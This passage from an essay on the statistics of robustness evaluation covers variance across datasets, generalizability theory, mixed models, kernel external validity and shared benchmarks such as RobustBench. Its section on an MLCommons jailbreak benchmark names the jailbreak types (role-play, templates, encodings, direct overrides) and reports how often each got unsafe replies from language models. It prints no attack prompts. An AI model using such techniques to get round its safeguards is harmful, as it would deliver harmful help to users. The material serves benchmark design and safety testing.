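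With several datasets, researchers can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting $\sigma^2/n$ from the variance of the measured gains. The invented defence in section one gained ten points in the original experiment and nine, four and one in the follow-up. The average is 6 and the variance is 18. If each test used 10,000 images, sampling error accounts for only 0.25 of that variance, so the estimate of $\tau$ is about 4.2 points. But with only four datasets, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 points for the average gain and from about 2 to 16 points for $\tau$.

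A standard deviation of 6 points is not excessive. In the text experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on realistic altered examples raised robust accuracy by about 12, 32 and 10 points on three datasets, a standard deviation of about 12 points.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed this way of splitting up variance for test scores. A pupil's mark for an essay depends on the pupil, but also on the topic, the examiner and the day. Older reliability theory put everything except the pupil into a single error term. In 1963, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser proposed generalizability theory, which estimates how much each source contributes to the variance in scores. An examining board can then work out whether a second examiner or a second essay would make the marks more dependable.

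Robustness researchers can use the same reasoning when both the dataset and the network's architecture vary. If they test every architecture on every dataset, with $K$ architectures, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{\tau_d^2}{D}+\frac{\tau_k^2}{K}+\frac{\tau_{dk}^2}{DK}+\text{sampling error}$$

The third term covers interactions, such as a defence that does unusually well with one architecture on one dataset. Suppose $\tau_d=6$, $\tau_k=4$ and $\tau_{dk}=3$, and the researchers can run ten comparisons. Ignoring the small sampling error, the standard error is 4.5 points with ten datasets and one architecture, 4.0 with five datasets and two architectures, and 4.7 with two datasets and five architectures. Ten datasets with one architecture is not the best design, even though results vary more across datasets than across architectures, because testing only one architecture leaves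 $\tau_k^2$ undivided.

The size of each component depends on the population. If researchers only care about one architecture, they can treat architecture as fixed and drop $\tau_k$ from the calculation, but then they can't generalise the result to other architectures.

### Yarkoni's argument

In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that many researchers make claims about one population but calculate statistics for another. Psychologists usually treat their participants as a random sample of people. Few treat their stimuli, tasks or research sites as samples, although they mean to generalise over those too. Ignoring the variation among stimuli, tasks and sites can greatly increase the false positive rate.

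In one of Yarkoni's examples, researchers have people read either neutral words or words related to cleanliness, then judge the morality of actions described in short stories. The researchers test particular people with particular stories and words, then conclude that cleanliness makes moral judgements less severe. If they use only a few stories, the effect may be specific to those stories.

Researchers can make the same mistake with datasets. Suppose a defence has an average effect of zero over all datasets, with $\tau=6$ and $\sigma=50$ as before. Researchers test it on one dataset and calculate the error bar from the images alone. They find a statistically significant effect about 62% of the time with 1,000 images, and about 87% of the time with 10,000. Most of these effects are real for the dataset tested. The mistake is to present them as effects of the defence in general, and a bigger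 test set makes it more likely.

Daniel Lakens, who reviewed Yarkoni's paper, replied that scientists propose a theory, derive a prediction and test it, rather than generalising from particular observations. On this view, the general statement comes before the data, and a successful test only corroborates it. In *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, Yarkoni (2020) answered that a successful prediction doesn't establish the theory, since other causes could have produced the same result. To infer the theory from the result, one must also assume that the result would be unlikely if the theory were false. In the example above, that assumption is badly wrong, because a defence with no average effect gives a significant result 87% of the time.

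*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) objects instead that psychology already has two established ways of assessing generalisability, trying to refute theories or trying to confirm them, and that Yarkoni's proposal can't replace them. The proposal would require researchers to define every possible way to put a concept such as cleanliness into practice. The paper argues that this is impossible, and that the concept can't be reduced to those ways in any case.

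This objection applies to $\tau$ too. Nobody has a list of all image datasets from which to draw ten at random, so the population behind $\beta$ and $\tau$ is always somewhat vague. Trying to refute a claim can also take less work, because a single dataset on which a defence clearly lowers robust accuracy refutes the claim that the defence always helps, and we don't need to define a population to show this.

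However, developers usually want to know how much a defence will help, and refuting a general claim doesn't give them an estimate. If the population is vague, that is a good reason to name a narrower one, such as colour photographs from phones, and state the result for that. It doesn't justify using the error bar of 0.5 points, which is correct only if the population is a single dataset.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

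*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) applies this reasoning to the questions within a benchmark. It separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

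Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators may ask each question several times. With $Q$ questions and $R$ tries at each, the variance of the measured score has two parts, like the variance of the average gain:

$$\frac{v_{\text{between}}}{Q}+\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{QR}$$

Differences between questions and inconsistent answers to the same question both add to the uncertainty of generalized accuracy. Only the inconsistent answers add to the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed.

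Two hypothetical models each score 83% on 200 questions, with ten tries at each question. The first gets the same 83% of the questions right on every try and always fails the rest. The second has an 83% chance of answering any question correctly on each try.

| Model | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right or always wrong on a question | 0 | 2.7 points |
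| Equal chance on every question | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

More tries would help only with the second model. For the first, evaluators need more questions.

Real benchmarks show milder versions of this contrast. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, a set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. One task has word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

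To estimate these quantities, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. A mixed model combines fixed effects, here the ability of each language model, with random effects, here the difficulty of each question. In a simple version, the probability $p_{mq}$ that model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly follows

$$\log\frac{p_{mq}}{1-p_{mq}}=a_m+b_q,\qquad b_q\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2)$$

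where $a_m$ is the model's ability and $b_q$ is higher for easier questions. A model with an ability of 1.6 has an 83% chance on a question with $b_q=0$, a 93% chance on an easier one with $b_q=1$, and a 40% chance on a hard one with $b_q=-2$.

Keller and colleagues tested the mixed-model approach in simulations and on 22 language models with three benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared it with two methods that average the scores directly. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different confidence intervals. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated tries narrowed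 them, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

The mixed model's extra precision depends on further assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check. The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can also change a conclusion. Some pairs of language models differed significantly only in benchmark accuracy, so one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but there was no clear evidence that it would be better on similar ones.

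The mixed model also estimates each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimates. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

Generalized accuracy applies only to questions similar to those tested. A narrow interval on GPQA-Diamond indicates how a model would do on more science questions of that type, but not how it would do on contracts or medical records. For the invented defence, the equivalent calculation treats the 10,000 images as a sample of CIFAR-10-like pictures and gives the error bar of 0.5 points. A mixed model can also include a random effect for the dataset, but researchers need several datasets to estimate it.

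### Whether a second study would agree

The variance formula applies to a numerical gain, but much of section eight concerned rankings, for which a standard error makes little sense. Matteucci and Neumann's *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* instead estimates the probability that two studies of the same size would reach similar results.

Researchers can divide the parts of an experiment into fixed factors, which stay the same, and random factors, over which they want to generalise. In one example, three language models each look for the one move that gives checkmate in a chess position. The number of worked examples in the prompt is a fixed factor and the position is a random factor. The result for each position is a ranking in which the models that find the move tie for first and the others tie for second.

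Two replications use the same fixed factors but draw new values of the random factors independently. Kernel external validity is the probability that their results differ by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{KEV}=\Pr\big[\mathrm{MMD}(R,R')\le\varepsilon\big]$$

$R$ and $R'$ are the two collections of results, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between them. It depends on a kernel, a rule that assigns a similarity to any two results, with 1 for identical ones. If $s(R,R')$ is the average similarity over all pairs with one result from each collection, then

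$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=s(R,R)+s(R',R')-2\,s(R,R')$$

In an invented example, two studies each compare defences A and B on four datasets. The kernel equals 1 if the same defence wins on both datasets in a pair and 0 if not. A wins on three datasets in the first study and two in the second. The average similarity is 0.625 within the first study, 0.5 within the second and 0.5 between them, so MMD² is 0.125 and MMD is about 0.35.

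Matteucci and Neumann set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ through a more intuitive quantity, the dissimilarity $\delta$ between two single results, which ranges from 0 to 1. For this kernel, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\delta}$. The two studies disagree at a $\delta$ of 0.05, which gives a tolerance of 0.32, but agree at a $\delta$ of 0.1, which gives 0.45. If A has an 80% chance of winning on any dataset, two studies agree at the stricter tolerance 36% of the time with four datasets each and about 92% of the time with 20 each.

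The kernel determines which differences between results count, so each kernel corresponds to a research question.

| Kernel | What it compares | Research question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | The position of one chosen method | Does this method keep its place? |
| Jaccard | The set of top methods | Are the best methods the same ones? |
| Mallows | The order of every pair of methods | Do all the methods keep their order? |
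| Radial basis function | The numerical scores | Are the scores similar? |

A study's external validity can be high for one question and low for another. For example, if the same defence ranks first in every setting but the order of the others varies, two studies will find the same best defence but different full rankings.

A study can also have high external validity even if the ranking changes from one dataset to the next. Suppose A wins on exactly half of all datasets. Two studies with 50 datasets each will agree about 98% of the time, but they will show only that neither defence reliably beats the other. Ties can have a similar effect. In one of the paper's case studies, a large benchmark of language models, some tasks had external validity close to 1 at any study size. This can happen when most models fail most parts of a task and so tie.

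### Thirteen datasets from twenty experiments

The method also estimates how many conditions a study needs. Chance differences between replications shrink roughly with the square root of the study's size. If $q(D)$ is the value that MMD stays below in 95% of pairs of replications with $D$ datasets each, then for large studies

$$q(D)\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt D}\qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*\approx\left(\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

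where $D^*$ is the required number of datasets. Researchers can estimate $c$ from a small preliminary study by repeatedly drawing pairs of smaller studies from its results and measuring how far apart they are. For instance, if $q$ were 0.355 with ten datasets and the tolerance were 0.312, they would need $10\times(0.355/0.312)^2$, or about 13.

Matteucci and Neumann demonstrate this on an earlier comparison of 32 encoders, methods for turning categories such as city names into numbers that a classifier can use. The dataset is the random factor, while the classifier (a decision tree), the lack of tuning, and the metric are fixed. They chose the Mallows kernel because they wanted to know whether the ranking of all the encoders stays the same, and they required two studies to agree 95% of the time.

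They set $\delta$ to 0.05. With 32 encoders there are 496 pairs, so two rankings with that dissimilarity put about 25 pairs in a different order. For this kernel, it gives the tolerance of 0.312. The procedure then ran in batches of ten datasets:

- After ten datasets, the estimated requirement was still more than ten, so the study continued.
- After 20, the estimate was 13. The study already had more than that, so it could stop.
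- As a check, the researchers carried on to 30 and 40 datasets, and the estimate was 12 both times.

Using all 40 results, the researchers estimated that two studies of 13 datasets would agree 97.5% of the time, which is above the target. They simulated the experiment by drawing existing results in batches. The check is not fully independent because the 40 results include the 20 used for the earlier estimate.

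In a separate test on random rankings of eight methods, ten preliminary results were enough to choose a study size whose true probability of agreement was within ten percentage points of the target, and with more than 20 results it was within five. This is encouraging for such small preliminary studies, but the test used one artificial distribution. The encoder study also had some missing results, which the researchers replaced with the worst rank without measuring the effect on the estimates.

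The number 13 applies only to this classifier, metric and question. When Matteucci and Neumann examined whether the best encoders stay the same, with $\delta$ at 0.1, the median number of datasets needed across 48 combinations of fixed factors was about 15. A robustness researcher would need a new preliminary study for each threat model held fixed.

### When the tested conditions don't represent the target

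Mixed models and kernel external validity both treat the tested conditions as a sample from the population of interest. In the validity framework from section one, this assumption needs its own evidence, which neither calculation provides. Matteucci and Neumann acknowledge that their estimates apply to the pool of conditions in the study and extend to new datasets only if that pool is representative.

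Suppose a defence gains an average of ten points across ten datasets of everyday photographs, with a standard error of two points, but would gain only one point on chest X-rays. Adding 40 more photograph datasets would narrow the confidence interval around ten points, and two studies that each sampled from the 50 datasets would almost always agree. A hospital that relied on either study's estimate for chest X-rays would still overestimate the gain by about nine points.

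Researchers can make part of this problem visible by adding a level to the model. Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of the average gain between domains, such as photographs, X-rays and satellite images, and let $G$ be the number of domains tested, each with the same number of datasets. The variance of the average gain becomes

$$\frac{\omega^2}{G}+\frac{\tau^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Dn}$$

With $\omega=8$ and the other parameters as before, the standard error is 8.2 points for ten datasets from one domain and 4.1 for ten datasets from five domains. Researchers can't estimate $\omega$ from one domain, just as they can't estimate $\tau$ from one dataset. With several domains, they can leave one out, predict its result from the others, and check whether the measured gain falls inside the predicted interval. Repeated misses would show that the intervals are too narrow for new domains.

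The pool of published datasets is probably not representative either. Researchers choose datasets that are free, familiar and small enough to run experiments on, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Datasets can also share a source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the same larger collection of tiny web images, so testing on both provides less evidence than testing on two independently drawn datasets.

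Attacks fit the sampling model worst of all, because an attacker doesn't choose them at random. Averaging over datasets is reasonable if the system will process many kinds of images, but an average over attacks can hide a serious weakness, as section four showed. It is therefore better to treat the threat model as a fixed factor and report the worst result alongside any average.

### Reasoning from stated differences

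Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim took another approach, known as causal transport or transportability, in papers from 2011 onwards. Researchers state how the new population differs from the one they studied, rather than treating it as another random draw. They then work out whether the old results can be adjusted for those differences.

The statement takes the form of a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and extra marks show which variables may behave differently in the two populations. Everything without a mark has to work the same way in both. In one of their examples, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, they can take the effect in each age group from the trial and weight it by New York's age distribution:

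$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

$P$ refers to the population studied and $P^*$ to the target population. The outcome is $y$, the age group is $z$, and $do(x)$ means that the researchers set the treatment to $x$ themselves.

The same formula works for two trained classifiers, one with a defence and one without. Section two showed that robustness depends heavily on pixel values, so a developer might sort the test images by how close their pixels are to black or white. The numbers are invented.

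| Type of image | Gain from the defence | Share of tested images | Share of target images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly black and white | 20 points | 50% | 10% |
| Many greys | 4 points | 50% | 90% |
| All images | | average gain 12 points | predicted gain 5.6 points |

The developer needs only one tested dataset that contains both types, plus enough unlabelled images from the target to measure how common each type is. A mixed model would need more than one tested dataset. The fitted lines in section eight also predict results on new images, but only when many networks have already been tested on those images, and they don't show why the change occurs.

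The prediction of 5.6 points depends on there being no other relevant difference between the test data and the target. If the target's camera also adds noise and the gain on grey images there is actually one point, the true average is 2.9 points, and the calculation would not reveal the error. If the target contains colour images and the test data had none, there is no measured gain for them to put into the formula. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out which combinations of stated differences allow an adjustment, but they take the diagram as given. For neural networks, researchers often don't know which properties of an image belong in the diagram.

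The two approaches can support each other. If a measurable property such as the share of grey pixels explains three quarters of the variance between datasets, the unexplained part of $\tau^2$ falls from 36 to 9. The standard deviation around a prediction for a new dataset falls from 6 points to 3, before allowing for errors in estimating the relationship. Researchers need several datasets to check that the property predicts the gain, and a causal argument to expect it to keep predicting the gain elsewhere.

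A developer who can label and attack some images from the target can also test the prediction directly. With 1,000 such images and $\sigma=50$, the measured gain has a margin of error of about three points. That is precise enough to distinguish a gain of 5.6 points from the original 12, but not from 2.9.

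## Shared benchmarks across platforms, contexts and threat models

A developer who attacks 1,000 of a hospital's images learns how well a defence works at that hospital, but other hospitals can't easily compare the result with their own. A shared benchmark lets teams compare results because they all test their systems under the same conditions. The benchmark's designers have to decide which parts of the experiment to fix and which to vary.

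Shared benchmarks need to hold constant everything besides the systems themselves that could make two scores differ: the test data, the definition of a mistake, the perturbation budget, the attack code, the computation an attack may use, and the scoring rule. Naming the attack isn't enough because, as Cinà and colleagues report, public libraries often contain rewritten versions that nobody has checked against the original code.

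Shared benchmarks need to vary whatever their conclusions are meant to cover. If every test image goes straight from a file into the network, the benchmark provides no evidence about robustness across platforms, even if it includes many attacks.

### A grid of 180 tests

Suppose designers want to compare five detectors of AI-generated pictures. They choose three platforms (Facebook, Telegram and X), three contexts (news photographs, profile pictures and insurance claims) and four threat models (no attacker, an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who can query it, and one who knows it fully). Covering every combination takes 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 180 tests. At ten hours of computing each, that is 1,800 hours. If every combination needed 13 datasets, as in the comparison of encoders in section nine, there would be 2,340 tests.

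A planned subset can cut this by two thirds. The designers number the platforms and contexts from 0 to 2, the threat models from 0 to 3 and the detectors from 0 to 4, and run a test only if the four numbers add up to a multiple of three. This leaves 60 tests, or 600 hours. For each detector and threat model, they run three tests instead of nine, for instance these:

| | News | Profiles | Claims |
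| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | test | | |
| Telegram | | | test |
| X | | test | |

The pairing of platforms with contexts changes for other detectors and threat models, so every pair of settings occurs together in at least three tests. If each platform and each context raises or lowers a score by a fixed amount, the average of the three tests equals the average across all nine combinations of platform and context, because each platform and each context appears once in the three tests.

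The subset can mislead when one particular combination matters. Suppose a detector scores 60% in eight of the nine combinations but 6% on insurance claims sent through Telegram. Its true average is 54%. The one pattern of the three that includes the bad combination gives an average of 42%. The other two give 60%, and designers who use either of them never see the 6%. A planned subset is therefore much safer for estimating averages than for finding the worst case.

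Testing only 60 of the 180 combinations also makes causes harder to identify. The full grid can separate one overall average, 11 differences between single settings, 44 interactions between two settings and 124 interactions between three or four. Sixty results can't determine all 180 quantities, so the designers have to assume most interactions are small. In this subset, an unusual effect of certain platforms in certain contexts can look like an unusual effect of certain attacks on certain detectors.

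When a detector scores low under a threat model, the designers can run the six missing tests for that pair. Doing this for five of the 20 pairs brings the total to 90 tests, still half of the grid. The extra tests help explain the failures the subset found, but they won't reveal failures for the other 15 pairs.

### RobustBench

RobustBench, the leaderboard from section one, varies the classifier and fixes almost everything else. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for each one. The rules make scores more reliable, but they also exclude randomised defences that might work, which Croce and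 colleagues acknowledge as a potential bias.

Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained network. Without the network, an entry counts as unverified, and the organisers may remove it. Separate leaderboards cover ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes and common corruptions.

All ℓ∞ and ℓ2 entries are tested with AutoAttack, which flags a score as possibly unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient-based attacks have finished. One paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for its defence, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of that drop, so Croce and colleagues reran it with 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered robust accuracy to 7.40%.

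The leaderboard also accepts results from outside researchers who adapt an attack to a particular defence. It shows both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score from any evaluation, and the top-ranked network can depend on which score is used. In the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, a WideResNet-94-16 ranks first on CIFAR-10 with 73.71%, and a network that uses the MeanSparse method is second with 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only AutoAttack scores and ranks the MeanSparse network first with 75.28%. The network's lower score of 73.10% apparently comes from an additional evaluation.

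Small departures from the protocol also matter when the lead is 0.61 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested leaderboard networks on a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

The network that led on CIFAR-10 in 2021 is eleventh in this list, but the list has no networks newer than 2024. The table gives the leading network in each ℓ∞ and ℓ2 category. Its last column comes from Bunzel, who compared 184 defended networks with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture.

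| Dataset and budget | Leader's accuracy, unaltered images | Leader's robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, all defended networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 8.5 points |

RobustBench reports accuracy on unaltered images, but its leaderboard doesn't show buyers how much of that accuracy is lost by adding a defence. Estimates of this loss are rough because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

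Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, because the tested changes may not represent all realistic threats. In an example from their software guide, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest artificial fog, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions, so reporting only the average would hide this failure.

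### MultiRobustBench

The OODRobustBench study in section eight kept the attack and changed the images in most of its tests. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) instead varied the attack, testing 16 defended networks on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. Three types limit the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the change. The others recolour the image, shift its pixels slightly, stretch it elastically, alter its JPEG representation in one of two ways, or limit the change by an estimate of how different the image looks to people. None of the networks had trained on all of these attacks.

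Raw accuracies are hard to combine because some attacks are much stronger than others. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each network with a reference, a small ResNet-18 trained against exactly the attack in question. If $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ is the accuracy of network $h$ under attack $P$ and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the reference's accuracy, the competitiveness ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

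For each attack, a network's score is its accuracy divided by a reference accuracy, times 100. A network with 30% accuracy scores 60 if the reference is 50%, and 150 if the reference is 20%. Scores can exceed 100 because a larger network can be more accurate than the reference. One leaderboard ranks networks by their average score over all attacks, and the other ranks them by their lowest score.

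The highest average score is 67.76, from a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with extra data. The highest worst-case score is 3.30, from a different network trained against changes that people would barely notice. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, that network must have been right at most 3.3% of the time under its worst attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The three networks with the highest worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth on the average and have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, about 72%.

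Adding or omitting a single type of attack can also reverse a finding. When Dai and colleagues trained networks for longer, the average score generally rose, but elastic attacks alone caused the worst-case score to fall. If the benchmark had left them out, longer training would have appeared to improve both scores. Extra synthetic images raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score, and smaller ResNets generally did better than larger ones, contrary to earlier results for single attacks.

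Another measure, the stability constant, divides the difference in a network's accuracy between two attacks by the difference in their difficulty. I wouldn't use it to rank networks. If accuracy differs by 20 points between two attacks whose difficulty differs by 0.01 points, the constant is 2,000, although the denominator may be mostly noise. One network has a constant of 1.75, while others on the leaderboards have values in the thousands. But the calculation compares attacks known from training with other attacks, and only 0.55% of the attacks were known from this network's training, so there were few comparisons in which a large difference could appear.

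The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10, because running so many attacks on large networks or ImageNet would take too much computation. It also follows RobustBench's entry rules, so it has the same gap for randomised defences.

### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Suppose system A has robust accuracies of 70%, 70%, 70% and 10% under four conditions, and system B has 50% under all four.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Winner |
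| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 55 | 50 | A |
| Median | 70 | 50 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | 50 | B |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 50 | B |
| Conditions with a score of at least 60 | 3 | 0 | A |
| Conditions with a score of at least 40 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Mean ratio to a reference that scores 80, 80, 80 and 20 | 78 | 109 | B |

Which of these rules is correct depends on the purpose. If the conditions are four kinds of weather, a weighted mean makes sense, and A is better as long as the fourth kind occurs less than a third of the time. If they are four attacks and the attacker can choose among them, the worst case is the better guide.

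The mean also depends on how finely the designers divide the conditions. If they add two more versions of the fourth attack and A scores 10% on both, its mean falls to 40% and B wins, although neither system has changed. Such duplicates don't affect the worst-case score, but a single badly measured condition can determine it.

Even the worst of the four scores may be too favourable to B. An attacker who can pick a different attack for each image succeeds whenever any of the four works. If B fails on different images under each attack, it may fail on every image under at least one of them. Its union score, as defined in section four, could then be 0%, while A's could be as high as 10%. Designers should therefore publish the result for each image under each condition, so that users can combine the results by their own rule.

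### A shared jailbreak benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how much jailbreaks weaken language models' safeguards. MLCommons is a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks. Earlier jailbreak benchmarks each defined harm differently, so their results were hard to compare with one another or with those of ordinary safety tests. This one uses the standard from AILuminate, a separate MLCommons safety benchmark.

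The standard rates each reply from 0 to 2 on two questions: whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and whether it helps someone carry it out. For nine of the eleven hazard categories, a 2 on either question makes the reply unsafe. A reply that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions for it scores 0 and 2, so it counts as unsafe. A neutral description using common knowledge scores 1 on both, so it counts as safe. For the other two categories, privacy and sexual content, only the second question applies.

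The researchers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 per category, to eight models with downloadable weights. They sent each request in its plain form and again after rewriting it with jailbreaks. The Resilience Gap is the fall in the share of safe replies:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{safe}_{\text{plain}}-\mathrm{safe}_{\text{attacked}}$$

Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. Hazards that the models handled well in plain form were often the most affected. Unsafe replies about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective, with 35.7% unsafe replies, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text.

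The overall gap depends heavily on which models the researchers included. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points. I calculate that the five larger models averaged about zero, so a panel with equal numbers of smaller and larger models would have had a gap of about ten points. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but that version used different models, prompts, attacks and graders, so the drop isn't evidence that models became safer.

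Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether the models had recognised the jailbreaks, whether they had failed to understand the rewritten requests, or whether the automatic judge had misread their replies.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't have transferred to the benchmark itself, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies would flag at least that share of a perfectly safe model's replies. The check used 859 replies to different prompts, partly from different models, and probably included more borderline cases than the benchmark.

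If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it. If the judge makes more errors on attacked prompts, it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 7% of replies are truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge catches 83.6% of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe replies to plain requests and 12% of safe replies to attacked ones, the measured unsafe rates will be 10.5% and 17.0%, a gap of 6.5 points that is nearly as large as the real result. Maple and colleagues say the errors may vary between conditions but don't report them separately, so I would treat the overall gap as provisional.

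MLCommons publishes the rating rules, the types of attack, the judge's error rates and each model's overall result. Only authorised auditors and researchers can inspect the attack prompts, the code and the judge's configuration. MLCommons is also withholding each model's results for single hazards until it can give margins of error. Maple and colleagues call the release a design study, a term from generalizability theory, because it should show which parts of the test contribute most to the variance. The human labels, for example, varied more with the model that wrote the reply than with the person who labelled it, so the team plans to label replies from more models next time.

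### Proposals from NIST

RobustBench and the MLCommons benchmark run scripted tests without users. In a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, NIST (2025) also studied how people use a system. NIST defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, including real-world contexts and users' expectations.

The pilot had three tasks: discussing television series without revealing the plot, planning meals, and planning trips. Each application went through three kinds of testing. Model testing used prepared prompts, in red teaming people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing people used it for its task. Annotators rated the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

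*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Contextual Robustness Index uses a tree to combine individual ratings into one risk score from 0 to 10. Most steps take a mean, some field-testing steps take a median, and the last step takes the maximum of the three kinds of test. I have added the mean for comparison.

| | A: trips | B: television | C: meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
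| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Each application's overall score is the highest of its three test scores, and that score came from a different kind of test for each application. C's came from model testing, which had only a small sample, while the people who used C in field testing gave it a risk score of just 2.03. Taking the maximum is reasonable for a warning system, but it tends to pick the score with the largest upward error. If all three true scores were 3 and each measurement had a standard deviation of 1, the maximum would average about 3.8.

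NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each application did a different task. The pilot filled three of the grid's nine cells and never tested two applications in the same context, so it can't separate the effect of the application from that of the task. Greenberg and colleagues also advise against ranking models by these scores until the method accounts for uncertainty. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the three kinds of test can disagree than that any application is robust.

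Two later drafts give guidance on designing evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. The practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The announcement lists no final version.

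NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft from August 2026, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to build an assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST is also preparing an outline for a general testing standard, which it hopes standards bodies will take up. The outline may change before they adopt it.

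The proposals suit different purposes. AI 800-2 could make separate benchmark results easier to compare and reproduce, but automated tests can't cover everything an evaluator needs to know. A TEVV-Athlon can fit a hospital's own patients and procedures, but two hospitals that choose different Events can't compare their scores. ARIA uses the same three kinds of test for every application, so results should be comparable once NIST tests several applications on the same task.

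### Objections and replies

Teams can tune their networks to a fixed public test. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a network on RobustBench's 10,000 test images and submits the one with the highest score. At a robust accuracy of 73%, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, so the highest of 20 independent scores would be about 0.8 points too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, because similar networks tend to fail on the same images, but the top entry currently leads the next by only 0.61 points.

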